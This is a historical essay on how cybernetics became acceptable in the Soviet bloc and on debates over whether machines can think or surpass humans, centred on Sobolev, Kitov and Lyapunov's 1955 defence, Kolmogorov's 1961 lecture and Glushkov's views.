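# Soviet and Eastern European debates on whether machines can think and surpass humans

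## How cybernetics became permissible in the Soviet bloc

From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, mathematicians, philosophers and writers in the Soviet bloc argued over whether machines could think or outdo people, and what would follow if they did. The Soviet bloc here means the Soviet Union and its communist-ruled allies in Eastern Europe, mainly Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Most of the argument went on under the name of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. In the bloc, the word also covered computing and what is now called artificial intelligence.

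Wiener started from feedback. A governor on a steam engine senses the engine's speed and closes the valve when the engine runs too fast. Similarly, nerves carry signals about the position of a hand to the brain, which corrects the movement. The same mathematics describes both, so Wiener concluded that one science could treat animals and machines alike as systems that take in, store and use information. That comparison conflicted with official Soviet philosophy, which firmly distinguished machines, organisms and societies. Until 1955, Soviet authors could discuss cybernetics in the open press only to condemn it.

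### The official philosophy and its two errors

Dialectical materialism held that everything is matter in motion and that matter develops through qualitatively different levels. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, called these levels forms of motion of matter: mechanical, physical, chemical, biological and social. Each arises from the one below but cannot be reduced to it. A living cell is made only of chemicals, but knowing every reaction in it would not explain how a species adapts, nor would knowing everything about human bodies explain why workers strike. New levels appear through the passage from quantity to quality, the law that enough change in amount or complexity produces a new kind of thing. The standard example is water, which gets steadily hotter until it reaches boiling point and turns to steam.

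A Soviet scientist could make two errors here, idealism and mechanism. Idealism meant treating mind or ideas as more basic than matter or independent of it, as in the belief that thoughts could exist without a brain. Mechanism meant explaining a higher level entirely by the laws of a lower one, as the French physician La Mettrie did in the eighteenth century when he described man as a machine.

Critics accused cybernetics of both idealism and mechanism. Wiener had remarked that information is information, not matter or energy. According to the historian Slava Gerovitch, writing in Nautilus, critics exaggerated this passing remark into a claim that information had nothing to do with matter, and argued that this led to religion. As evidence of mechanism, they cited the London professor John Young, who called the brain a giant computing machine with 15 billion cells, compared with the 23,000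 valves of the largest machine then built. An anonymous critic who signed himself "Materialist" objected that Young treated number as the only difference between the brain and the machine, though he did not dispute the figures.

Cybernetics was accused of both mechanism and idealism. The two charges sound contradictory, and some of the criticism was plain abuse, but there was reasoning behind it. If thinking is a pattern of signals that valves can carry as well as nerve cells, then the brain does nothing a machine could not do, which is mechanism. The pattern also starts to look separate from any particular matter, which is idealism. The law of quantity and quality did not settle the issue, because a philosopher could cite it to deny that the brain was just a bigger calculator, while an engineer could cite it to support the hope that a complex enough machine would acquire a new quality of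 its own.

### The campaign of 1950–54

In January 1950, *Time* magazine put a computer in military uniform on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. In May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, replied with an article mocking American "thinking machines" and capitalists who dreamed of replacing class-conscious workers and soldiers with obedient robots. Gerovitch infers from the article's content that Agapov knew about cybernetics only from *Time*. Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities, and Soviet libraries withdrew Wiener's book.

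The size of the campaign is hard to establish. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, names eight publications from these years and describes a "deluge" of popular titles after 1952, so the full number was higher. The critics borrowed freely from one another, though. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, who wrote two of the fiercest attacks, took much of his argument from Agapov. Circulation probably mattered more than the number of titles. Pospelov and Fet (1998), in *Очерки истории информатики в России* (Essays on the History of Informatics in Russia), reprint the entry on cybernetics from the 1954 edition of the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary*, whose editors called the field a "reactionary pseudoscience". That edition had a print run of one and a half million copies.

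The fullest indictment was Materialist's 1953 article "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", in *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy), the country's leading philosophical journal. Among other things, Materialist accused the cyberneticians of trying to replace the work of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov with analogies to radar sets and thermostats, and of leaving out consciousness because they could not ascribe it to a machine. Pavlov had studied the brain processes behind learned behaviour, which he called higher nervous activity, and Soviet philosophers treated his work as the scientific basis of a materialist psychology.

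The remaining objections were political. Wiener had predicted that automation would leave people of average ability with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Materialist called this a capitalist fantasy of factories without strikes, asked who would then buy the goods, and added that American computers were used mainly to guide missiles. Soviet readers did not learn at the time that Wiener had meant the prediction as a criticism of a society that values everything by buying and selling, or that he had refused to do military research.

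### Computers without cybernetics

Materialist praised computers for their speed and accuracy, noted that Soviet engineers used them too, and listed the bridges and tall buildings they would help to design. He accepted the computer as a tool, a very fast adding machine, but objected to using it to explain the brain or society.

This distinction let the state condemn the theory while building the machines. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction began competing to build large electronic computers for military calculations. The Academy's machine was the BESM and the ministry's was the Strela, which won in 1954. Its seven copies ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb and missile defence and simulated nuclear strikes. Wiener's book stayed available in secret military libraries, so the first Soviet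 readers to take cybernetics seriously were mostly military personnel.

Specialists had to choose their words carefully. Gerovitch explains that even "logical operations" was risky, because a hostile reader could take it to mean that machines reason. Specialists said "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". On a strict reading, an engineer who said a machine had memory was assigning a property of living things, a higher form of motion, to a lower one. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication came out in Russian in 1953 in a collection titled *Transmission of Electrical Signals in the Presence of Noise*. Logic had been under suspicion since 1950, when *Voprosy filosofii* printed an attack on the logician Sofya Yanovskaya for the Russian edition of a textbook by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann. The journal printed her letter of self-justification directly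 after the attack.

### The rehabilitation of 1955

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a computer design bureau in 1951 or 1952 and decided that the official verdict was wrong. He drafted a defence with his former teacher, the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov. To give it authority, they recruited Sergei Sobolev, a full member of the Academy of Sciences and one of the mathematicians behind the Soviet atomic bomb. The editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to print the defence if the Central Committee of the Communist Party gave permission. Peters dates the visit to the editors to 1952, which would mean the journal ran Materialist's attack after this agreement, but Dmitri Pospelov, who lived through these events, describes the defence as a reply to Materialist.

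Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov that the official line on cybernetics needed to change but could not change immediately, and advised them to lecture first. Stalin's death in March 1953 had made such a change thinkable, and the two then spent about a year and a half lecturing. Pospelov recalls that a 1954 session at Moscow University was so heated that it needed two long breaks, during which the speakers tried to calm the philosophers and biologists in private.

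The defence appeared in August 1955 as "The Main Features of Cybernetics". Flores (2022) provides a full English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics*. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov divide the field into information theory, the theory of electronic computers and the theory of automatic control. They then compare the nervous system to a computer, a comparison Materialist had condemned. A nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a relay is either on or off, and a computer solves a problem by a long chain of such yes-or-no choices. A program can also make a machine respond more reliably to a signal the more often the signal is repeated, and "forget" the response if the signal stops, which resembles a conditioned reflex.

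They limit the comparison between the brain and the computer. One bad contact can stop a computer, they note, whereas the brain keeps working when single cells fail. They also argue that the brain develops itself without end, which a machine will never fully do, and that machines will no more replace the brain than an excavator replaces hands. They are more combative about modelling, which means reproducing some of a thing's behaviour or structure in another system, and call the electronic modelling of nervous processes "profoundly materialistic". They even suggest that foreign reactionaries may have spread idealist readings of cybernetics on purpose, to hold Soviet science back.

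The same issue carried a second defence, by Ernest Kolman, a Czech-born Bolshevik philosopher. His record made him hard to suspect of liberalism, as he had long denounced mathematicians, some of whom knew him as the "dark angel". He had also spent time in a Stalinist camp after the Second World War. In a 1954 lecture, he had used the hostile picture of capitalism to defend cybernetics, arguing that the enemy would hardly pay for institutes and congresses merely to discredit Pavlov when propaganda was cheaper.

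Kolman's philosophical argument was better. In *Co je to kybernetika* (1956), the Czech version of the article, he argued that processes that differ in quality can share a quantitative form. Mechanical, electrical and physiological oscillations are different, but a single theory covers them all. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out electromagnetism by analogy with an incompressible fluid without supposing that electricity was a fluid. An analogy between brain and computer was therefore legitimate as long as nobody took the two to be identical.

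Kolman's argument is weak in its treatment of "memory". He ridicules a British firm for claiming that its electronic mouse, which learns its way through a maze, has a memory. A few pages later he defends the word for a computer's storage unit and says that no better term exists. He reasons that the rate at which people forget nonsense syllables follows a curve that can be derived from theory as well as from experiment. The article gives no rule for deciding when such a curve justifies using the same word for people and machines, and much of the later dispute was about that question.

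Publication in *Voprosy filosofii* amounted to a change of official position. The 1955 reprint of the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary* dropped the entry on cybernetics. A Czechoslovak journal for mathematicians and physicists published both articles the next year, the first as *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956), by Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov. The change began earlier in Poland, where three writers published dialogues on cybernetics in a Warsaw philosophical journal in 1954. Peters counts these dialogues as the first sign of the turn, although Kolman lists the three writers among the one-sided critics. In East Germany, the philosopher Georg Klaus argued for cybernetics.

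### How unusual the episode was

The media theorist Friedrich Kittler wrote that Stalin had excommunicated cybernetics as one of the worst bourgeois deviations. Peters thinks this exaggerated. There is no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign or knew much about cybernetics, and Peters considers the whole episode typical of Soviet science. Soviet ideologists treated classical genetics, structural linguistics, relativity and the chemist Linus Pauling's theory of resonance in much the same way, some of them more harshly. One Soviet information theorist remembered the philosophers denouncing cybernetics with a certain fatigue, as a "normal pseudo-science". The defenders of cybernetics also used familiar tactics, and the field's later decline fits a recurring pattern of early innovation and stagnation in Russian technology.

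Pospelov portrays the officers and academicians who fought conservative philosophers as heroes. In his account, the philosophers would otherwise have held informatics back for decades, as they did genetics.

Pospelov's account reflects his own part in the events, but he and Peters explain different things. Peters argues convincingly that the critics who attacked cybernetics knew so little about it that almost any American science would have served as a target. He says less about why the ban on cybernetics collapsed little more than five years after Agapov's article. Pospelov's explanation is that the armed forces needed computers, and so supplied the writers who defended cybernetics and protected them. This fits the careers of Kitov and Sobolev.

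### Reading texts written under censorship

The way cybernetics won acceptance affected what Soviet authors later wrote about thinking machines. They needed clearance to publish, and custom required them to support their claims by citing Marx, Engels and Lenin. Kolman defends analogy as a scientific method by citing Stalin, who had compared the Germany of the 1840s with the Russia of the early twentieth century as centres of revolution. This need not be why Kolman himself accepted analogy. Censors also cut translations. The 1958 Russian edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* omitted every passage that a reader could take as criticism of the Soviet system.

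Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov insist on a "fundamental, qualitative difference" between human thought and the workings of a computer, and Pospelov reads this as protection against the charge of mechanism. He may be right. But Lyapunov argued at length along the same lines in a lecture to engineers in June 1954, saying that even when a machine seems to act creatively, the creative work belongs to the person who wrote its program. An author is more likely to believe a position he defends with reasons to different audiences than one he states only in a sentence at the end of a paragraph. Many Soviet scientists also drew real inspiration from the philosophy, so they did not always invoke it just to protect themselves.

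Both opponents and supporters of thinking machines called themselves materialists. Opponents did so because they refused to reduce the living brain to abstract signals, and supporters because they refused to grant the brain any power beyond nature. Kolman warned that people who reject every analogy between organic and inorganic processes are often hiding a belief in a special life force. The critics of the early 1950s found open idealism in Wiener's remark about information, while Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov quoted it with approval, taking it to mean that a computer's "thinking" comes from the program a person enters and not from the machine itself.

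### Berg's Council and Turing's question

On 10 April 1959 Aksel Berg, an admiral and engineer who had been deputy minister of defence for radio electronics, reported on cybernetics to the Presidium of the Academy of Sciences. The Presidium then set up a Scientific Council on Cybernetics, headed by Berg, with the status of a research institute. Lyapunov became one of Berg's deputies, and for the first two years Lyapunov's Moscow seminar did most of the Council's practical work. In 1961 the Communist Party's programme named cybernetics as a means of building communism, and in 1962 about a thousand specialists attended a Moscow conference on the philosophical problems of the field.

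The Council also sheltered disciplines that had suffered under Stalin. Geneticists could work under the name "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economists under "economic cybernetics", so a Soviet cybernetician of the 1960s might have no interest in thinking machines. Berg himself denied that machines think. But Andrei Kolmogorov, the country's leading mathematician, who wrote the respectful entry on cybernetics for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* in 1958, later argued in a well-known lecture that thinking beings could be made artificially.

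By then Soviet readers also had the best-known Western treatment of the question. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine, and tries to tell from their answers which is the machine. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

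The Russian translation of Turing's paper was published in Moscow in 1960 as a small book, *Can a Machine Think?*, edited by Sofya Yanovskaya, the logician who had been made to justify herself ten years earlier. Turing's game rests on what this report calls a functional definition of thought, which defines thought by what a system does, regardless of its material or origin. A reader schooled in the forms of motion of matter would have asked about material and origin first.

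## Kolmogorov's argument that a machine could live and think

Andrei Kolmogorov presented a functional definition of thought in "Automata and Life", a lecture at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961. He argued that if life and thought are defined by what a system does, then people could in principle build living and thinking beings out of digital parts. He counted himself among the "extremely reckless" cyberneticians who saw no limit in principle to what their methods could explain, including human consciousness.

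Kolmogorov had prepared the lecture for a faculty seminar that Yanovskaya helped lead. The faculty asked the university's guards to let in 442 outsiders, and the event moved from a large lecture room to the Palace of Culture at the university, apparently because of the crowd. Kolmogorov's former student Vladimir Uspensky took notes, and Pospelov and Fet print Uspensky's recollections alongside the texts of the lecture.

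### The texts and the five theses

Kolmogorov wrote fifteen theses, dated 1 March, which people could read in the faculty library before the talk. According to Uspensky, Kolmogorov departed from them considerably when he spoke. N. G. Rychkova, a colleague from Kolmogorov's laboratory, wrote a fuller version of the talk, turning her notes into a popular article for the October and November 1961 issues of *Tekhnika – molodezhi* (Technology for Youth). In a preface dated 25 August, Kolmogorov vouched for the essentials of her article, but said that some of the wording, and so some shades of meaning, were hers. A 1968 collection changed "Kolmogorov" to "I", which makes the article read as if he wrote it himself.

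In the preface he reduced the lecture to five theses:

1. Engels defined life as a special form of existence of protein bodies. This was correct as long as people knew only the life that had evolved on Earth. In the age of space flight they may meet beings that have all the practically important properties of living or even thinking creatures but are built differently, so science needs a more general definition.
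2. Electronics offers very wide possibilities for modelling life and thought. Computers work in separate arithmetical steps, but this is no serious limitation, because systems of very many "arithmetical" elements can acquire new qualities.
3. Suppose one defines being alive, or being able to think, purely functionally, for example by counting as thinking any material system that can sensibly discuss modern science or literature. Then one must accept that people could in principle create living and thinking beings.
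4. The actual successes of cybernetics in this direction are much more modest than popular books and articles suggest.
5. Progress in understanding higher nervous activity, including creative work, cannot take anything away from the value and beauty of what people create.

*Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968) reprinted the article, and the US Army commissioned an English translation of the book in 1970. The translation is unreliable in some important passages. For instance, Kolmogorov wrote that space travellers might meet unfamiliar "forms of motion of matter", which the translator rendered as "forms of living matter".

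### From protein to purpose

That mistranslation obscures how Kolmogorov kept Engels's term "form of motion of matter" but gave up Engels's definition of life. A creature made of something other than protein would still be matter in motion, organised at some level, so a materialist had no reason to rule it out in advance.

Kolmogorov then turned to purposive behaviour in place of protein. People usually say that a thing acts purposively if it can protect itself from destructive influences or help itself to reproduce. He admitted that the boundary is blurred. A seed crystal, for example, may grow in its surroundings but has no separate organs, and he treated it as one of the intermediate forms that were bound to exist.

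Kolmogorov also asked where purposes come from. Biologists describe heredity as if it aimed to preserve a species and let it improve. Kolmogorov argued that the system sets this aim for itself, by weeding out poor specimens and multiplying good ones. He wanted cybernetics to explain in general terms how ordinary causes produce systems that people can reasonably describe as having goals. Such an explanation would leave out chemistry and energy supply and cover only how a system comes to keep and accumulate information.

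Kolmogorov had not always held this view. In a draft encyclopedia article of January 1957, which Pospelov and Fet also print, he placed the goals of conscious human activity outside cybernetics. Two years later, in a preface to the Russian edition of a book by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, he wrote that the "purposive" work of machines has no independence and is only a technical appendage to human purposes. By 1961 he was asking whether machines could want things or set themselves tasks that their designers had not set.

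### A different question from Turing's

Kolmogorov objected to two quick ways of arguing that a machine could not live or think. One was to define a machine as something people make artificially each time, which rules out a self-reproducing machine by definition. The other was to point to mathematical questions that no formal system can settle. He replied that people cannot answer every question either. In a footnote to the fifteen theses he called this second argument the "mathematical objection", which was Turing's name for it, and he used another of Turing's labels further on, so he had clearly read the little book that Yanovskaya edited.

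He nevertheless thought that Turing had asked a slightly wrong question. Turing asked whether one can build a machine that nobody could tell from a person, which Kolmogorov called an elegant but formal way of putting the question. Kolmogorov was less interested in copying familiar human properties than in whether people could create new life, as highly organised as their own but perhaps very peculiar and quite unlike it. Such a being might do badly in the imitation game simply because it imitated humans poorly.

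Kolmogorov complained that science fiction writers had little imagination on this subject, though he liked Stanisław Lem's story "Friend", about a machine that wished to govern humanity. The Soviet novelist Ivan Efremov held that all perfect things resemble one another, which would mean that any advanced being must have two eyes and a nose, perhaps of a slightly different shape. Kolmogorov asked why a highly organised being should not look like a thin film of mould spread over rocks.

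Two people spoke after the lecture. Alexander Esenin-Volpin called for a science of how living beings ought to behave, because humanity would soon be dealing with unfamiliar creatures, both those it made itself and those on other planets. He warned against assuming that either kind would be like people. Igor Poletaev, a colonel who had written the first Soviet book on cybernetics, called the lecture a great celebration.

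The mould is hard to reconcile with the third thesis. A system that can discuss literature sensibly is close to what Turing had in mind, and a film of mould presumably could not do this. However, Kolmogorov offered conversation only as an example of a functional definition. The ability to converse can be enough to prove that something thinks without being necessary for thought. This leaves open how anyone would recognise thought in a creature that does not talk.

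### How to recognise an unfamiliar mind

Kolmogorov listed three ways to study a mind: watch behaviour in detail, examine the brain, or rely on what he called sympathetic understanding. Someone who watches a cat or a dog attentively can tell what it wants without knowing any theory of reflexes. Birds and fish are harder to understand this way. Sympathy would not help with a wholly alien creature, and the investigator would have to rely on behaviour and structure alone.

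To show what this would be like, he reversed the positions and imagined an outside observer, with no sympathy for human beings or insight into their feelings, looking at human society as people look at an anthill. The observer would soon work out what railway timetables are for, because a person who loses one misses the train. A concert would be more puzzling. Many people come into a large room in the evening, a few of them climb onto a platform and make disorderly movements, the rest sit still, and then they all leave without discussion. A young mathematician, perhaps joking, had suggested a second puzzle, in which people enter a room, receive bottles of some liquid and begin to gesticulate senselessly. The observer would have to decide whether either event was a breakdown in the machine, and how the two differed.

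Kolmogorov's joke had a serious purpose. He wanted a single language in which scientists could describe the mechanisms behind the behaviour of all highly organised systems and tell one kind of activity from another. He presented this as a continuation of Pavlov's programme, which had shown that scientists could study behaviour and the brain without guessing at inner experience. He knew this would be hard. Uspensky remembers him saying, in one of the public lectures that followed, that people who intercepted a message between two advanced civilisations might be unable to tell it from noise, because the senders had coded it so densely.

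Nobody had yet defined will, thought or emotion exactly, but Kolmogorov believed that this could be done with the rigour usual in natural science. Anyone who denies this, he said, has no defence against solipsism, the view that only one's own mind certainly exists. (The English translator dropped the word "not" from this sentence and so reversed its meaning.) Kolmogorov did not spell out the reasoning, but Turing had argued similarly in 1950. A person knows other minds only from how other people behave and how they are built. If such evidence could never show that something thinks, it could not show that other people think. An opponent might answer that other people resemble him in their flesh and upbringing as well as in their conduct, and that a machine would not.

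### Whether arithmetic is enough

Even if the functional definition holds, digital machines might be the wrong kind of system to satisfy it. A digital machine consists of many elements that work in separate steps. Each element has only a few possible states, and its next state depends on the previous states of a few others. Kolmogorov thought the brain was probably arranged the same way, with some ten billion nerve cells as its elements. He considered two objections.

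One objection to Kolmogorov's argument was that living things use continuous movement as well as separate steps, since a slalom skier, for example, follows a smooth curve and must have planned it as one. Kolmogorov replied that the brain most likely produces its sense of a smooth line from an underlying discrete mechanism. The other objection was that brains are not fully deterministic, since chance affects what a given cell does. He answered that an engineer can feed chance into a machine too, but must do so carefully, because a prepared tape of random numbers stops being random if one keeps reusing it.

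Kolmogorov concluded that living organisms combine discrete and continuous mechanisms, with the discrete ones playing the leading role, and that nobody had a sound argument that discrete mechanisms are more limited in principle. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim they are. He did not show that the skier's brain works digitally, but he did not need to as long as a digital system could reproduce what the brain does.

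The philosophers also objected that a machine that only does arithmetic has no dialectics and so cannot produce anything new in kind. Kolmogorov suggested that they were used to finding dialectics only where infinity was involved. He said that living things depend instead on the "dialectics of the large", in which a large enough but finite number of arithmetical elements produces both continuity and new qualities. This was the law of quantity and quality, which he tried to give some mathematical content.

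### Small, medium and large numbers

Kolmogorov sorted whole numbers by what someone can do in practice with that many elements. In Russian he called them small, medium and large, which the English translation changes to low, medium and high. He had no use for the superlarge numbers above these.

| Class | What one can do with n elements | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Go through every circuit made of n elements, or every logical function of n arguments | 3 | 10 |
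| Medium | Go through the elements one by one, but not all the circuits | 1000 | 10^10 |
| Large | Not even go through the elements, only devise a system of labels for them | 10^100 | 10^(10^10) |

To show why 3 is small, Kolmogorov took a lamp connected to three switches, each of which can point left or right. The switches have 2^3 = 8 joint positions, and the wiring may leave the lamp on or off in each, so the lamp can respond in 2^8 = 256 ways. Each way is a logical function of three arguments, and a patient reader could write them all out. In general, n switches have 2^n positions and allow 2^(2^n) functions. Five switches allow 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 functions, which would take 136 years to write down at one per second, so 5 is no longer small for a person. Four is a doubtful case, since its 65,536 functions would take about eighteen hours, but he wanted his boundaries to hold only to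 an order of magnitude.

The figure of 10 for the machine does not fit this example. Ten switches allow 2^1024 functions, a number with 309 digits, which is far beyond even the person's entry for large numbers. By this count, the machine's limit would be about five or six switches. The 10 makes more sense for circuits, whose number grows more slowly as one adds elements. This mismatch does not affect the argument, which depends on the gaps between the classes.

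For a medium number he imagined a room with a thousand people in it. A visitor could shake hands with every one of them and end up with a sore hand. If the thousand also had to shake hands with one another in every possible pair, then in every group of three, and so on, they would never finish. His printed example of a large number is the visible stars, which nobody can count off with a finger but which astronomers have catalogued. It is a poor choice, since only a few thousand stars are visible to the naked eye. Uspensky's notes contain a better one. Kolmogorov told the audience that there could be 10^1000 poems of average length, and that no machine would ever go through them, however far technology advanced. (The table that he displayed in the hall also gave 10^1000 where the printed one has 10^100.)

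A machine is faster than a person and makes fewer mistakes, so its numbers are bigger in every class, but not by enough to move it up a class. A thousand, which is medium for a person, is still much too big to be small for a machine, and 10^100 is vastly bigger than 10^10. An ordinary laptop now holds more than 10^11 bits in its working memory, over ten times what Kolmogorov allowed, and still cannot come close to counting to 10^100.

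Kolmogorov used medium numbers to count the elements of a system and large numbers to count the possible systems of that kind. The memory of an animal or a machine is of medium size, but solving many problems by checking every possibility takes a large number of checks. Machines at any level of technology and culture will be unable to solve such problems unless someone finds another method. He therefore advised cyberneticians to look for the problems that do not need a search of this size.

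Kolmogorov had found a real difference in kind without appealing to infinity, which answers the philosophers' complaint in its own terms. But the difference is in difficulty, and nothing in the table implies that a system of ten billion arithmetical elements would feel or want anything. For that claim he relied on materialism, arguing that a human being is a material system of finite complexity and "very limited perfection", and can therefore be imitated.

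### What a model of consciousness would need

People who doubted that a machine could model consciousness often pointed to the ten billion nerve cells of the cortex and asked how many parts the machine would need. Kolmogorov answered that consciousness would need far fewer elements than the brain as a whole. He said that thought depends on large groups of cells, and that nobody can imagine a theorem stored in one cell made specially for it. He also argued that a person consciously takes in and processes quite little information each second. A slalom skier processes more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking. Once scientists know the laws of conscious life, he concluded, they will be able to model it without modelling all the processes beneath it.

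This is the most speculative part of the lecture, and Kolmogorov gave no measurements. The Czech philosopher Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics), confirmed from psychology experiments that people consciously process very little information per second, and added that this is probably only a tiny fraction of what the organism takes in. If conscious thought depends on the rest, a model of the conscious part alone might not work. Kolmogorov's own theses are consistent with this. He wrote that formal reasoning is not at the centre of a modern person's mind but is more like an auxiliary calculator, switched on as required, and that nobody had begun to analyse how consciousness works together with the subconscious.

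Kolmogorov's general conclusion was more cautious. Engineers could not build highly organised living beings with the technology of the day, and he thought it at least debatable whether the work would be worth doing even if they overcame the difficulties. But he knew of no sound argument, within a materialist view of the world, that building such beings was impossible. He saw the claim that it was possible as simply the modern form of two older beliefs, that life arose naturally and that consciousness has a material basis.

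Kolmogorov knew that many people found it humiliating that a machine could live and think. In his view, science had already destroyed comforting illusions, starting with personal immortality, and opponents had accused both Darwin and Pavlov of degrading human ideals. He thought the fear of being no better than a soulless automaton came from half-knowledge, and that a full understanding would replace it with wonder. As an illustration, he mentioned a poem of 400 printed letters, a purely digital message of about a thousand bits. The magazine's editors headed the last part of the article "Materialism is wonderful!", and Kolmogorov approved.

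### Against the enthusiasts

Kolmogorov criticized his allies as sharply as his opponents. He wrote in the theses that there was "a healthy side" to the campaign against exaggerating cybernetics. He thought cyberneticians had too simple an idea of how living things process information and ignored what other sciences had learned before cybernetics existed. He expected the first fault to correct itself as simple ideas failed in practice, but thought the second needed a systematic struggle, especially in the training of young specialists.

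Kolmogorov's examples were unkind. He said that most of the work he had seen on machine-composed music just stitched together scraps of existing tunes. He also described a speaker at a meeting in the Moscow House of Writers who claimed that a new medicine now belonged to experts in automatic control, because the body runs on cycles and differential equations describe cycles. The speaker concluded that engineering colleges should take over the teaching of doctors. Kolmogorov allowed that such experts might help with particular problems, but only after a colossal amount of retraining.

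He also described how little cybernetics had covered. Cyberneticians could model the simplest conditioned reflexes, which all vertebrates have, and formal logic, which appeared only at the latest stage of human development. They had hardly touched anything in between, including the skier's well-judged turn. Language belonged to this middle ground, because people spoke long before they reasoned formally. Everyone recognises a well-made sentence, but nobody could yet pass that knowledge to a machine. He thought faultless machine translation was possible, if at all, only into and out of Latin, whose rules were complete enough. Here he assumed that a machine would need the rules first, but later translation programs learned from large amounts of text instead.

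### The letter to Berg

Rychkova's article caused some alarm before it appeared. Berg, as head of the Council on Cybernetics, sent Kolmogorov an inquiry. Kolmogorov replied with the five theses and a copy of the original fifteen, in a letter that Pospelov and Fet later published. He defended Rychkova, writing that the trouble came from the content of his own theses and not from defects in her account, in which he saw nothing "criminal". He expected the theses to provoke great disputes and meant to defend them in a more serious publication, which would take time. He also wrote that the ideas were not really new and that many Soviet colleagues shared them.

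The magazine's editors had agreed to listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, if he found it quite unacceptable for a popular version to come out before the serious one. The article came out that autumn, so Keldysh presumably did not object. Kolmogorov's papers include an outline for a longer work on the foundations of cybernetics, which begins with the stability of crystals and ends with artificial living beings. But the collections of 1968 and 1988 still used Rychkova's text.

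Kolmogorov sent a copy of the letter to Lyapunov, Berg's deputy, with a short note in which he doubted whether he had been wise to include the fourth thesis in this reply. He said that he had thought the thesis through carefully, but that he had been writing for cyberneticians, as part of an internal discussion, and now relied on Berg's wisdom.

Kolmogorov worried about the fourth thesis, which says only that cybernetics had achieved less than its admirers claimed, rather than the third, on artificial thinking beings. He gave no reason, but the most likely one is that the field's enemies could have used a written admission of this kind from the country's leading mathematician. Berg was the field's protector and had to justify it to the Academy and the Party. The same thesis appeared in a popular magazine a few months later, which suggests that Kolmogorov worried less about who might read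 it than about putting it in an official answer. Berg did not accept the third thesis. In 1962 he wrote that only the living nerve cells that make up a human brain can think.

The lecture made Kolmogorov a public figure in the dispute. Artobolevsky, Kobrinsky and Kolman wrote replies to it. In January 1962 he spoke about it again at the House of Writers, where the organisers had to move to a bigger hall, and six days later at the Polytechnic Museum, where all the tickets were gone. Tondl saw him as representing extreme optimism, but noted that he had once been sceptical about cybernetics. Kolmogorov told the writers that a digital machine could in principle model any complex system that really exists, but that "in practice" he was "a great sceptic".

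## Glushkov and other mathematicians on machines that exceed people

Kolmogorov argued that people could build a thinking being but said little about whether it would think better than they do. Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982), who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, came to that question through practical work. He expected machines to do a growing share of running the economy and developing science. By the 1970s he had calculated that planning the Soviet economy took more arithmetic than the human race could do by hand. Yet he held that no machine would ever be cleverer than humanity.

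Glushkov trained as an algebraist, and in his 1955 doctoral thesis he solved a generalised version of one of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900. According to Revich's biographical essay *Виктор Михайлович Глушков*, Glushkov was teaching at a forestry institute in the Urals when he read "The Main Features of Cybernetics" and a computer textbook by Kitov, and the two did much to shape his later career. In 1956 he took over the Kiev laboratory that had built the first Soviet computer, and by 1962 he had turned it into the Institute of Cybernetics. The heart surgeon Nikolai Amosov later moved his department of biological cybernetics there.

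Glushkov had also read Hegel at school, and he wrote some twenty articles on philosophical questions. He credited philosophy with keeping him from joining the many scientists who predicted in the late 1950s that machines would translate better than professionals within five years. Kitov had written in 1956 that a translation program would need several thousand instructions but posed no difficulty in principle. Glushkov recalled that he had seen how badly such forecasts underestimated the problem.

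### Cleverer than a person, but not than humanity

Glushkov used the title "Thinking and Cybernetics" for an article in the first issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1963, a piece in the newspaper *Izvestia* that July, and a pamphlet in 1966. *Evolution of Philosophical and Socio-Economic Views of Academician Victor Glushkov* (Pikhorovich and Samarsky, 2022) quotes at length from a four-page reprint, which is too short to be the whole journal article. In the reprint, Glushkov writes that cybernetics adds to the study of thinking the aim of modelling thought with technical means and then using the model to automate mental work. He writes that it is not meant to replace the other sciences that study thinking.

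He seems to have seen no limit in principle to such modelling. Pikhorovich and Samarsky say he regarded consciousness as a function of the individual brain, so anyone who learned to reproduce the brain's activity would have an artificial intelligence. Revich places him among the scientists who agreed almost unconditionally that a machine can think.

The limit Glushkov did set was that machines cannot be cleverer than all of humanity together. He wrote that future machines, however clever, will remain creations of human genius, and that the collective human mind must always include whatever people have made to strengthen it.

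This argument is true by definition. If humanity's intelligence includes every machine that people build, no machine can exceed it, just as no employee can earn more than the company's total wage bill. This would be true even of a machine that outdid every living person in every subject. Glushkov came close to saying so himself when he added that human reason is truly all-powerful only if one counts the machines. He did not claim that people without machines would stay ahead of them, and the passage does not rule out a machine surpassing any one person.

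Glushkov also wrote that as long as human society exists, machines will be no more than tools with which people multiply their power over nature. He thought it "quite conceivable" that people would create machines and programs that set tasks for themselves and for each other, which was one of the abilities Kolmogorov had asked about. But the most important part of gaining knowledge, and the choice of the most general goals for transforming nature and developing society, would always remain the "prerogative" of human beings. A prerogative is a right rather than an ability, and Glushkov gave no reason why a machine that could set its own smaller tasks would be unable to set large ones.

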